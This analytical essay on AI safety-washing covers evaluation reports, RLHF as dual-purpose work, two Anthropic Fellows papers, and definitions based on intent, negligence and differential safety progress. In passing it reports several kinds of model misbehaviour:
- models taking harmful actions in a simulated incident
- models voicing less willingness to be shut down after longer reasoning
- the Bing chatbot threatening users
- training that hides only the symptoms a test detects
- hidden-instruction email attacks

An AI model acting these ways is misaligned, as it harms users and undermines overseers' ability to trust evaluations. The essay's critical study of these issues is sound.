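Developers can make a good test less informative by using it too often. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions of Claude 4 during training and used the results to guide the training. If a developer keeps adjusting each model until it passes, every model it releases will have passed, safe or not. The customers in the example believed that only 10% of unsafe models would pass the test. Even if that were true at first, the share could rise to 90% if training removed only the symptoms that the test detects. Training may instead remove the fault itself, and the developer can check whether it did by holding back some tests until training is finished.

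Even a careful reader of a developer's report may be unable to tell what result would have indicated danger. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that developers usually don't explain why their results, which often seem strong, indicate that a model is safe. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which did well on four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on three of them. OpenAI concluded that its models did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats, but did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. It did warn that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help, and in July 2025, three months after releasing o3, it applied stricter biological safeguards to a new product. OpenAI's conclusion could evidently change, but outsiders had no way to predict when.

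The complaint is still current. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's latest system card, thezvi asked what higher number would have triggered the company's next biology threshold, though he agreed that this model had not reached it.

### In defence of imperfect tests

Researchers have to try early methods to improve them. They could hardly have learned what refusal rates miss without measuring some, and if a team published nothing until its test was perfect, other people would have nothing to correct. GS Yuasa's nail test was a sensible experiment, but it was a mistake to conclude so much from doing it once.

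Weak evidence can be enough for some decisions but not others. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that AI models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still considers Anthropic "largely justified" in activating stricter precautions, because the tests made the danger plausible. The same results would have been a poor reason to remove a precaution, at least if a needless safeguard does much less harm than a missed danger.

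Authors can prevent much of the harm by stating a test's limitations. If the customers in the example learned that 90% of unsafe models pass, they would put the risk at 19% and would not be misled. Anthropic gave such a warning after it ran newer models through a simulation of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. The company wrote that it was therefore "cautious about how far these results generalize to the real world". The models might have held back if they had thought the victims were real, so the simulation could have made them look worse than they are.

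But a caveat helps only the people who see it. If half of the customers read it, the average estimate of the risk across all customers is about 11%, and those who missed it are as wrong as before. A caveat also has to be specific. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) warned that many tests were limited as indicators of safety, but a reader could not have used that warning to correct any particular score. Aаcaveat such as "Nine in ten of the models we had deliberately made unsafe also passed" would give readers a number they could use to do so.

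### What authors owe their readers

Authors should therefore estimate how often unsafe models pass their test. They can try the test on models with known faults, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Redwood Research argues that such exercises do not strongly support the claims of reliability that developers and outside evaluators now make. Authors who have no estimate should say so.

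They should also write down in advance which result would change their conclusion. The Deepwater Horizon crew might have found the bladder effect less convincing if accepting it had meant overruling a written criterion.

In its guidance for people who build evaluations, Anthropic asks them to test a model in the setting their claim is about, so that a claim about a consumer chatbot rests on tests of that chatbot. It also asks them to check AI graders against human experts, because an AI grader may pass a harmful answer that includes a warning.

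Readers also need to know the size of the test. If the developer claiming "40% safer" used only 100 requests, the old model gave 10 harmful answers and the new one gave 6. Two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. With 5,000 requests, the counts would be 500 and 300, and a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Outside testers can find mistakes that the people who did the safety work cannot see. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. The two companies compete for customers, so neither was disinterested, but they had designed their tests separately and were less likely to miss the same problems.

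How much responsibility authors have for a result depends on who will rely on it. A student who posts a rough test on a research forum can reasonably leave other researchers to find its faults. A developer should look for faults in its test before a hospital uses the score to decide whether to buy the model. If the developer discovers after the sale that rewording defeats the test, it should tell the hospital directly, since the hospital may never read the next system card.

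## Work that serves both safety and capability

Dual-purpose work improves safety and also improves capabilities or a product. The dual-purpose developer in the "40% safer" example told customers the truth and profited from it. Similarly, better brakes make a car safer even though they may also help the carmaker sell more cars. The profit is a reason to check the company's claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

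Arguments about such work often confuse whether it reduces risk, whether the company would have done it anyway for the product, and whether the company discloses its commercial motive. Suppose a filter prevents ten serious harms a month, and the company would have built it within a year anyway because customers want it. A safety team that delivers it six months early prevents 60 harms that the company would not otherwise have prevented. The filter keeps preventing harms after that, but the team can't take credit for them because the company would have had the filter by then anyway. If the company presents the filter as a sacrifice for safety when a customer's contract required it, the filter is still useful, but the company has misled people about its motives.

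### Training from human feedback

The longest argument about dual-purpose work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model trained only to continue text from the internet often fails to do what a user wants. In RLHF, people usually start by writing good answers for the model to imitate. They then compare pairs of the model's answers. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, then trains the first model to give answers the second scores highly.

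This procedure can teach a model to refuse to help with a bomb or to write a better summary, and developers use it for both, according to *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025). Users also like smarter models, so *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) suggests that researchers who want to avoid raising capabilities could model more lasting values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of people's preferences about tasks.

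Paul Christiano led some of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI because he was worried about alignment. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he defended that decision in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He had never expected simple versions of the method to be enough, because people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI system does, and a system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But he thought researchers would struggle to work on those problems before anyone had built the basic version and seen how it failed. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a way to train a model on scarce human judgments.

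He also argued that the commercial side effects were small. He thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well and that companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. He guessed "wildly" that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

The main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT, which he considered roughly GPT-3 with RLHF added. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained to imitate good conversations would have done about as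 well.

The best available comparison was between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained by imitation, and its text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano considered the improvement real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might have changed the training data as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023, as an example of what happens without RLHF. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

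The two ended up closer than they began. Once the critic explained that he put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2–5%. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the critic thought eight to sixteen. The critic estimated that RLHF accounted for at least half of this effect, which would make its share four weeks or more. Neither had much evidence for these numbers, but their estimates differed by weeks rather than years.

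Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter a great deal, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. This seems right, but timing affects both the harms and the benefits. If companies were about to develop RLHF, his work did less to speed up AI, but it also gave safety researchers less of a head start.

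The head start may not have been worth much. Christiano said the most compelling objection was that most of the follow-up work didn't go well with models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and studied something else in the meantime. He also thought the case against safety researchers helping to train large language models was stronger than the case against RLHF itself. Anthropic's founders have since said that Dario Amodei's safety team at OpenAI did some of the early work on scaling up models, partly so that people would take the team's forecasts, and safety, seriously.

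Opinions on RLHF still differ. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists added capabilities among the method's drawbacks and predicts that reinforcement learning will add many more. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) argues that the method has fundamental limitations as a route to safe or ethical AI. *The case for a negative alignment tax* treats the commercial appeal as an advantage. It describes a hypothetical technique that would remove the risk of extinction and improve capabilities so much that competitors would have to adopt it, and offers RLHF as an early and imperfect example. Developers do adopt a safety method faster if it is profitable, but profit gives them no reason to fix flaws that customers never notice, and Christiano expected the worst failures of RLHF to look fine to the people giving feedback.

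### Two papers from the Anthropic Fellows programme

Anthropic runs a mentorship programme in safety research called the Anthropic Fellows programme. In August 2025, a critic on LessWrong wrote that two papers from its latest round were clearly not primarily about AI safety. (Whether "safety-washing" was a fair word for this, and what applicants should have been told, are separate disputes.)

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In the simplest, a model reads that "you have an apple and an orange", followed by irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and has to say how many fruits there are. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 almost always answered two. With long reasoning, its accuracy on the version with probabilities fell to around 85–90%. When DeepSeek R1 chose its own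 reasoning length on questions with five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer. In another task, predicting students' grades, several models gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress when they reasoned for longer. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

The researchers also ran 15 sets of questions about safety. One set asked whether the model would mind being switched off. As the models reasoned for longer, the share of answers that expressed willingness to be switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3. Most other results were flat or noisy, and Gema and colleagues say they focused on this set because its trend was clear. When researchers try 15 sets on several models, a few clear trends may appear by chance. What a model writes about being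 switched off is also weak evidence of what it would do, and Claude often questioned whether its stated preference was real.

The critic complained that most of the paper has nothing to do with safety, which is a fair description of the experiments. A defender replied that research on inverse scaling had begun years earlier as a safety project, and that fellows who find something unexpected should be able to publish it. The paper still has one practical lesson for safety, which is that a developer that tests its model only with short reasoning may miss behaviour that appears with long reasoning. That lesson would be useful even if the result for Claude Sonnet 4 turned out to be a fluke.

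The other paper is harder to classify. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from the problem that people can't reliably label good and bad answers on tasks they can't do themselves. Their method has the model label the examples, and searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each set the score

*U* = *αP* − *I*

where *P* adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each label when it can see all the others, *I* counts contradictions (such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct), and *α* sets how much *P* matters. Suppose there are four labels and *α* is 1. If the model gives each label a 90% chance in light of the others, and nothing contradicts anything, the score is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.4. A set with 60% chances and one contradiction scores 4 × ln 0.6 − 1, or about −3.0, so the method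 prefers the first set. It starts from a few random labels, often eight, then adds or revises one label at a time and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score.

This worked surprisingly well. Wen and colleagues say they were initially very sceptical of their results and checked several times that they hadn't accidentally included the correct answers.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with labels from outside |
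|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) |

They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Judged by another Anthropic model, it scored about as well on average as an assistant trained with Anthropic's commercial human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and code.

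The critic thought this was among the most capability-improving things to research, and quoted the abstract's claim that the method "can improve the training of frontier LMs". He rejected two of the benchmarks as evidence of safety. One of them, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model knows that common misconceptions are false, so an honest model that believed the misconceptions would fail, and a model that knew the facts could pass and still lie about something else. Hendrycks and Mazeika had made a similar point in 2022, when they divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty and warned that improving accuracy plainly improves capabilities.

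Alpaca is supposed to test whether a reply is helpful and harmless, but the critic pointed out that almost all its requests are innocuous. In the paper's example, a user asks for a sudoku puzzle. One reply claims to have attached a puzzle, and the other starts explaining how sudoku works. Neither could hurt anyone, so the example doesn't test harmlessness. It does involve honesty a little, because the first reply apparently has no attachment.

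His deeper objection was that a set of labels can fit together and still be wrong about values. If a model has a clear idea of what flatters people, labels that always favour the more flattering reply may predict each other very well. The method can also miss what people want. In one of the paper's own experiments, the researchers pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better than guessing, because nothing about poetry in general would lead a model to that preference. A commenter defended the paper, arguing that models trained on people's unreliable labels may learn to exploit the errors, a problem the model's own labels might avoid. He admitted that this depends on good behaviour being the most natural thing for the model to learn, and on the method finding it. Wen and colleagues propose that people write the principles, use the method to judge which replies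 follow them, and then check that the model has understood the principles as intended. The critic had said that the paper didn't discuss such uses, so this passage may have been added later.

A follow-up, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), presents the method as one of several ways for language models to become more accurate without outside supervision. That fits the critic's description of the method as a way for AI to help train better AI. But the same analysis covers debate, which Christiano and others have long pursued to make AI safer, so being in this group doesn't show what a method is for.

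The broader defence was that research is "hits-based", meaning that a few projects produce most of the value, and that projects often change direction. The defender was content for one project in six to turn out not to be about safety and another to be dual-purpose, especially since he estimated that spending on capabilities was about 30 times spending on safety. This is a good reason to fund a range of projects, but it doesn't show that any particular paper is about safety. It would also be less convincing if projects that changed direction nearly always ended up helping the company's products, and two papers are far too few to tell whether they do.

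### X-Risk Sheets

The X-Risk Sheet, the questionnaire that Hendrycks recommended under Scholl's post, gives researchers a way to have these arguments openly. The paper that introduces it recommends that they report how much their method improves a safety measure, such as how well a model detects unusual inputs, and whether it also improves a standard capability measure, such as image recognition accuracy. If both rise together, the method may have brought no differential safety progress.

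The sheet does not require a direct link to a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that accidents usually have many contributing causes, so research can help indirectly, for example by improving safety culture or making safeguards cheaper. This is sensible, but it also makes the sheet easier to fill in. The commenter who feared that the sheets would encourage safety-washing argued that authors can find such a reason for almost any AI paper. His example was a forecasting paper whose sheet claimed that better forecasts could help political leaders cope with AI. He had worked on a forecasting platform for about two years and stopped because he didn't think it mattered for alignment. The sheets reminded him of the ethics questionnaires he had filled in as a psychology student, which people rushed through just before the deadline.

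A researcher who worked for Hendrycks replied that people already make such claims to funders and colleagues, and can change them to suit the listener. Once authors write a claim down, anyone can challenge it. The forecasting example supports this, since the commenter could attack the paper's reasoning only because it had been published. But a form that nobody challenges would be the box-ticking exercise the commenter feared. The researcher suggested requiring sheets only for papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety funding, which would spare other authors from inventing a reason.

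### Clear cases and a hard one

Suppose a developer fixes a flaw that lets strangers take over its AI assistant by hiding instructions in an email. Outside testers confirm that these attacks now succeed far less often, and the developer says in its announcement that business customers had asked for the fix. This is not safety-washing, even if the developer did it entirely for the money, because it named a risk, produced evidence that the risk fell, disclosed its commercial interest and claimed nothing more. If it also cited the fix as proof that it puts safety before profit, it would need separate evidence for that claim.

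A developer fixing a problem in its current model can test the fix on that model. A method for supervising models that outperform people at a task is much harder to judge, because it may be the only way to keep those models under control and may also let companies build them sooner. Researchers can be sincere, publish every result and openly describe the method's commercial uses, as Wen and colleagues largely did. Whether their work makes anyone safer still depends on whether the models learn the values people intended, and tests on today's models may be a poor guide to that.

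## Should intention define safety-washing?

On the intention-based definition, safety-washing requires someone who means to create an impression that he knows is false, or who doesn't care whether it is. Three things must be true:

- A claim or gesture makes an AI system or organization appear safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is.
- Somebody meant it to have this effect.
- That person knew the impression was false or did not care whether it was.

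Selective truths can count as safety-washing because the definition concerns the impression people get rather than the literal words. Marketers who choose "40% safer" because a focus group liked it also meet the definition if the model is no safer than before. They don't meet it if the claim happens to be true, even though they behaved the same way.

### A dispute about "accidental safetywashing"

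In an August 2025 post in *evhub's Shortform* on LessWrong, Evan Hubinger urged more people to apply to the Anthropic Fellows programme. Hubinger works at Anthropic and has told readers elsewhere to bear that in mind when he praises the company. The critic of the two fellowship papers, whom others in the thread called Joseph, was replying to this post. He advised applicants to make sure they wouldn't end up on a project that wasn't about safety.

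Another commenter, Thomas, defended the programme and mentioned safety-washing as one of the field's bigger problems. Someone replied that branding capabilities research as safety research was surely a central example of safety-washing, then added that the researchers had not done this intentionally and suggested "accidental safetywashing" as a better term.

Thomas thought this made about as much sense as "accidental first-degree murder". In his account, safety-washing happens when a company wants good publicity and so produces no research, fake research, or safety-themed research by people who mostly don't care about extreme risks, so little benefit can be expected. He argued that the fellowship didn't fit, because most of its projects were aimed at safety and its mentors cared about the subject. He was more worried about papers that use "alignment" as a buzzword, and about companies that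 present techniques their products needed anyway as safety work.

However, wanting good publicity is different from meaning to deceive. A company could want the publicity, believe in its research and still pay for work that achieves little, so Thomas's own account may not require the kind of intention his comparison suggests. The comparison also fits the law poorly. Under American federal law, a killing during a robbery can be first-degree murder even if the robber meant only to rob. Lawyers also have a separate word, manslaughter, for many unintended killings. If "safety-washing" covers only deliberate cases, people will need another word for unintended ones.

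Oliver Habryka replied that most greenwashing and safety-washing involve no "conscious optimization and obvious scheming". American law on deceptive advertising gives him some support. The Federal Trade Commission, which also applies this law to environmental claims, does not have to prove that an advertiser meant to deceive. But the commission is deciding whether to stop an advertisement, which is different from deciding whether the advertiser deserves an insulting label.

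A commenter who knew several of the papers' authors asked why people didn't just call the work "bad safety research". He thought the critics disagreed with the authors about how research makes AI safer, and he had no problem with that disagreement. But he thought "safety washing" attacked the authors' motives, and he was fairly confident the accusation was false.

His alternative is politer but has a different meaning. A paper on improving models' reasoning may be excellent research wrongly labelled as safety work, while a paper on preventing AI catastrophes may be accurately labelled but bad research, perhaps because it tested only three models. "Mislabelled research" would be closer to the original complaint and would also imply nothing about motives.

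### From accusation to intention

The acquaintance's objection suggests an argument for the intention-based definition, although nobody in the thread set it out in full:

1. To call work safety-washing is to accuse the people responsible for it.
2. It is fair to accuse people only if they are at fault.
3. People are at fault for creating a false impression only if they meant to create it and knew, or did not care, that it was false.

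It would follow that calling something safety-washing is fair only when somebody intended to mislead.

People usually use the term "safety-washing" to accuse someone. Similarly, hardly anyone describes their own work as greenwashing unless they are admitting fault. Hendrycks and his co-authors apply "safety-washing" to benchmarks, which have no motives, but the criticism then applies to whoever advertises the scores as progress in safety.

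The claim that accusations require fault also seems right, provided it covers only accusations. Habryka objected to treating a hypothesis about researchers' motives as a personal attack that needs unusually strong proof. Police can investigate a suspect on much less evidence than a court needs to convict. Similarly, readers can ask whether a company's interests have shaped its safety research before they have enough evidence to say so.

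The weakest part of the argument is the claim that someone is at fault only for what they intend, because people also blame each other for carelessness. Even if the argument worked, it would show only when it is fair to use the word "safety-washing". "Misleading" is also a criticism, but a map can be misleading even if the person who drew it was honest.

### The tobacco scientist

Habryka argued mainly from financial incentives. In any other industry, he wrote, people would be suspicious of "safety researchers" who worked on "cigarette safety" at a major tobacco company. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake, perhaps trillions, so he wanted people to take seriously the possibility that a safety researcher at such a company is motivated by money rather than concern about risk. He had not looked into the two papers and made no claim about their authors.

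Tobacco companies sold "light" cigarettes that gave off less tar in machine tests, but smokers inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers. An engineer could have worked sincerely to lower the machine's reading while his employer used the lower reading to reassure smokers who might otherwise have quit. In the 2006 fraud judgment against the manufacturers, the judge found that they had falsely marketed these cigarettes as less harmful. The "40% safer" announcement has the same weakness because it relies on a fixed test that doesn't reproduce what users do.

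The authors' acquaintance thought the comparison with tobacco researchers left out how people enter AI safety. Many AI safety researchers had joined a community devoted to the dangers of AI because those dangers worried them, spent years in it, and then gone to work with colleagues from it. As he understood it, tobacco researchers had no similar history with the dangers of cigarettes. If people who did have that history began publishing papers in favour of cigarettes, he would allow some chance that money or pressure had corrupted them. But he would think it quite likely that they were just wrong, perhaps because they heard mainly from people who agreed with them or saw distorted data.

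Habryka answered that most people who go through the fellowship have not spent many years in the safety community. The acquaintance said he had meant their supervisors. Habryka also thought a sincere start offers little protection. A tobacco company's statisticians had presumably trained for years under honest professors who taught them not to lie with statistics, and they still found ways to see their work as good.

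The community researchers come from may not be independent of the industry either. A commenter in *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* says that one of Meta's co-founders largely funds the effective altruism world, and that many of its influential members have close personal and financial ties to AI companies. The commenter gives no figures, and such ties don't show that anybody's judgment is biased. But they would make the community less reassuring, just as owning tobacco shares would for people working on cigarette safety.

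The acquaintance also expected that if researchers at Anthropic were deliberately safety-washing, some true believers would have quit and said so. To his knowledge, nobody had, even in private. Habryka said he had spoken to people who had worked closely with Anthropic and would describe the situation that way. He said they kept quiet in public partly because the company had asked people to sign non-disclosure agreements, though it said it did not plan to enforce them. He added that many former employees and collaborators of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX knew it was reckless, but few spoke about it publicly before it collapsed.

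Nobody can check what Habryka's unnamed contacts told him, but he is right that silence proves little. If five people had seen deliberate deception and each had a one-in-ten chance of going public, there would still be a 59% chance that none of them would (0.9⁵). Safety researchers do sometimes speak out, as Leike did about OpenAI, but he criticized the company's priorities and did not accuse it of faking its safety work.

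If someone took up AI safety out of fear of a catastrophe, that is decent evidence that they aren't deliberately misleading people about it. It is much weaker evidence of how they will judge a result after five years of company shares and friendships. The acquaintance's reply works reasonably well against a charge of intentional safety-washing, but Habryka said nobody in the thread had made that charge. He thought people mostly take part in safety-washing without realizing it. The acquaintance wrote that this was "NOT what I thought people used the word safety washing to mean".

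### Is "mistaken" the simpler explanation?

Another reason to be slow to allege intent, according to the acquaintance, is that deliberate safety-washing is a more complex hypothesis than "this person is wrong", so it needs additional arguments. He said this had nothing to do with manners, and that he was in favour of saying things that are rude and correct.

Accusing someone of deliberate deception requires more evidence than saying their claim is wrong. Every deliberately false claim is also false, so deliberate falsehood can't be more probable than falsehood. But calling a claim an honest misjudgment also goes further than calling it wrong, because it adds that the person's interests didn't produce the mistake, and simplicity is no reason to assume that.

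In a hypothetical set of 100 false safety claims, 10 are deliberate, 40 come from people whose interests skewed their judgment, and 50 are honest mistakes. All 10 deliberate claims favour the company, as do 36 of the skewed claims and 25 of the honest mistakes.

| Origin of the false claim | All false claims | Claims that favour the company | Share of claims that favour the company |
|---|---|---|---|
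| Deliberate | 10 | 10 | 14% |
| Skewed by interests | 40 | 36 | 51% |
| Honest misjudgment | 50 | 25 | 35% |

Learning that a mistake helped the company raises the chance of deliberate deception only from 10% to 14%. It also makes honest misjudgment noticeably less likely, and bias becomes the leading explanation. The acquaintance said he would object much less to someone who thought a researcher was probably sincere but biased, and who saw a 10% chance of intentional safety-washing. Habryka could accept that estimate and still say the researcher was probably safety-washing, because he thinks sincere bias can count as safety-washing.

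### Negligence

A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message didn't mean to hit anybody, but most people would blame him. He was negligent, which means he failed to take reasonable care. A developer can also be negligent, for example by announcing that its model is safer without asking its own testers what they found.

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor. Someone is negligent, on his account, if he skips a precaution and

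*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident without it, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a week of testing with reworded requests would cost a developer $50,000. If there is a 5% chance that it would reveal a flaw in time to save customers a loss of $10 million, skipping it exposes them to an expected loss of $500,000. The developer ought to run the test.

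For AI, *P* and *L* are hard to know because, as a comment under *Beware safety-washing* points out, nobody knows the correct approach to safety. This is a good reason not to call a developer negligent merely for preferring one research programme to another. It is a much weaker excuse for an unchecked announcement, since a developer doesn't need a theory of how to control superintelligence to read its own test results before advertising them.

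### Wilful ignorance

Some people avoid evidence because they suspect what it would show. *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a US Supreme Court case, involved a company that copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents without telling him it was a copy. The court said that people are wilfully blind if they believe something is very likely true and deliberately avoid finding out. The law can treat them much like people who know.

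An AI developer could do the same by hiring outside testers without telling them that its engineers suspect rewording will defeat the safeguards. The testers find nothing, and the company reports this accurately. The company isn't certain that the model is unsafe, so it doesn't strictly know that it is misleading anyone. It arranged the tests because the answer mattered to it, so it isn't indifferent to the truth either.

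A strict intention test would therefore give companies that fear being accused of safety-washing a reason to cancel their tests. Suppose two developers both suspect that rewording works. One tests this, finds that it does, and announces "40% safer" anyway. The other makes the same announcement without testing. Both mislead their customers equally, but under the strict definition only the developer that ran the test has safety-washed.

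Supporters of the definition can fix this without giving up intention. They can follow the Supreme Court's approach and count someone as safety-washing if they think the impression they give is probably false and deliberately avoid checking. Adding negligence would be a bigger change, because a negligent person may never have suspected that the impression was false.

### Whose intention counts?

The people who do safety work are often not the people who advertise it. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* uses the term "align-washing" for companies' use of alignment work to market themselves as safety-conscious. They might do this to avoid stricter rules or to attract talented, idealistic engineers. The researchers could be sincere, and their results could be sound, while a publicist knowingly makes the company look more careful than it is.

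The intention-based definition can handle this case if critics accuse the publicist. It works less well when knowledge is spread across an organization, as it was at the developer whose communications staff hadn't seen the testers' report on the missing tests. No one there both intended to give the false impression and knew it was false.

Critics could rarely prove the charge even when one person had both, since documents like the tobacco memos seldom become public. This objection isn't decisive, because people can use a word for things that are hard to prove, and they can say "probably", as the acquaintance suggested. But a critic who follows the definition would have to say "probably" nearly every time, even when anyone could show that the company's claim was false.

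### Blame without intent

Describing a practice is different from blaming a person. In another discussion on evhub's page, about what Anthropic should do differently, a commenter worried that the company was harming the AI safety field by hiring so many of its most capable people. The commenter didn't think it was unethical to work there, but wrote that a workplace influences people in ways that are hard to notice or avoid, even when they are sincerely trying to do what matters for safety.

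In the dispute over the fellowship, one participant half-jokingly proposed the word "safetywishing", which the people it described might find easier to accept. The same participant doubted that blame changes much, and gave the example of a passenger on a crowded subway car who has crushed a stranger's food without noticing. The passenger will probably apologize if told "you smashed their food", but will look blank if somebody announces that he is there to hold the passenger accountable. The participant admitted that a passenger who was being paid not to look might be hard to persuade.

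Another participant thought that a gentler word than "safety-washing" wouldn't help, because the people accused of it mainly object to being held responsible. On this view, a scientist who gives a tobacco company scientific cover is responsible for doing so even if he has persuaded himself that his work is fine.

How much blame someone deserves seems to depend on what he could have found out and done about it. The acquaintance reasonably did not expect junior researchers who needed a job to stand up to an experienced mentor. An executive who approves an announcement can ask for the test results and delay publication until he has read them. If he doesn't ask, he deserves more blame than a new fellow who helped write the test, even though neither meant to mislead anyone.

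A company can also correct a misleading claim before anyone has settled who was at fault, just as a carmaker can recall faulty brakes while still investigating its engineers. It may be more willing to do so if critics haven't accused its staff of lying.

### The four developers

Under the intention-based definition, it is clear which of the four developers that might have announced "40% safer" would be safety-washing, though widening the definition changes the answer for one of them.

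| Developer | Intention only | Intention or wilful ignorance | Intention, wilful ignorance or negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-persuaded | No | Usually no | Probably yes |
| Mistaken | No | No | No |
| Dual-purpose | No | No | No |

The knowing developer meant to mislead its customers. The mistaken developer was neither dishonest nor careless, and the dual-purpose developer told the truth.

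The self-persuaded developer's staff believed their announcement, so they didn't intend to deceive anyone. They weren't wilfully ignorant in the Supreme Court's sense either, unless they still suspected that the model was unsafe and avoided checking. But they had the rewording results and explained them away, which a reasonably careful team would not have done. Habryka thinks most safety-washing is roughly of this kind. If he is right, the strict definition excludes most of what he calls safety-washing.

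## Should effect define safety-washing?

Critics who can't show what a company intended can still define safety-washing either by what the company's work achieved or by what people came to believe about that work.

Under the risk-based definition, work is safety-washing if people call it safety work but it doesn't reduce risk. Under the belief-based definition, a company or researcher is safety-washing if the way they present something leads people to overestimate how safe it is or how devoted the company or researcher is to safety. Neither definition requires intent to mislead.

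A project can be safety-washing under the risk-based definition but not the belief-based one, or the reverse. Suppose a team openly reports that the filter it spent six months on blocks nothing dangerous. The team called its project safety work and reduced no risk, but nobody has a false belief about the filter, so this is safety-washing only under the risk-based definition. A company with a small but useful safety project might advertise it as typical of everything it does, as Chevron allegedly did with its butterfly preserve, which would be safety-washing only under the belief-based definition.

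### Differential safety progress

In their 2024 paper on safety benchmarks, Ren and colleagues developed the risk-based definition furthest. Because models were becoming more capable anyway, they looked for differential safety progress rather than measuring risk itself, and recommended that developers claim to have improved safety only if they had made such progress. They wrote that people can exploit the vagueness of "AI safety" to present capability gains as safety gains, "intentionally or not", so the problem they describe doesn't depend on motives.

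Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point of capability goes with 5 extra points on a safety test. A developer releases a model that is 2 points more capable and scores 12 points higher on the test. The developer could truthfully advertise a 12-point improvement, but the increase in capability alone would account for 10 of those points, so the differential progress is 2 points.

Ren and colleagues wanted to know which safety test scores track capability so closely that a higher score gives little information about safety work. They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They standardized the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

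They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differ most. This sum, the first principal component, gives each model a capabilities score:

*C* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here *z* is the model's rescaled result on a benchmark and *w* is that benchmark's weight. The scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen 1.5, and accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. In a discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the paper, one of its authors said he suspected that a plain average would have given very similar results.

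Finally, they compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, the formula is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A result of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The table compares five imaginary models on two safety tests.

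| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test X | *d*² | Rank on test Y | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 14 |

With five models, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 120, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 for test X and 1 − 84/120 = 0.3 for test Y. A developer could expect to do better on test X just by building a more capable model, but could not count on this with test Y.

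Ren and colleagues give correlations as percentages and call anything below 40% low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

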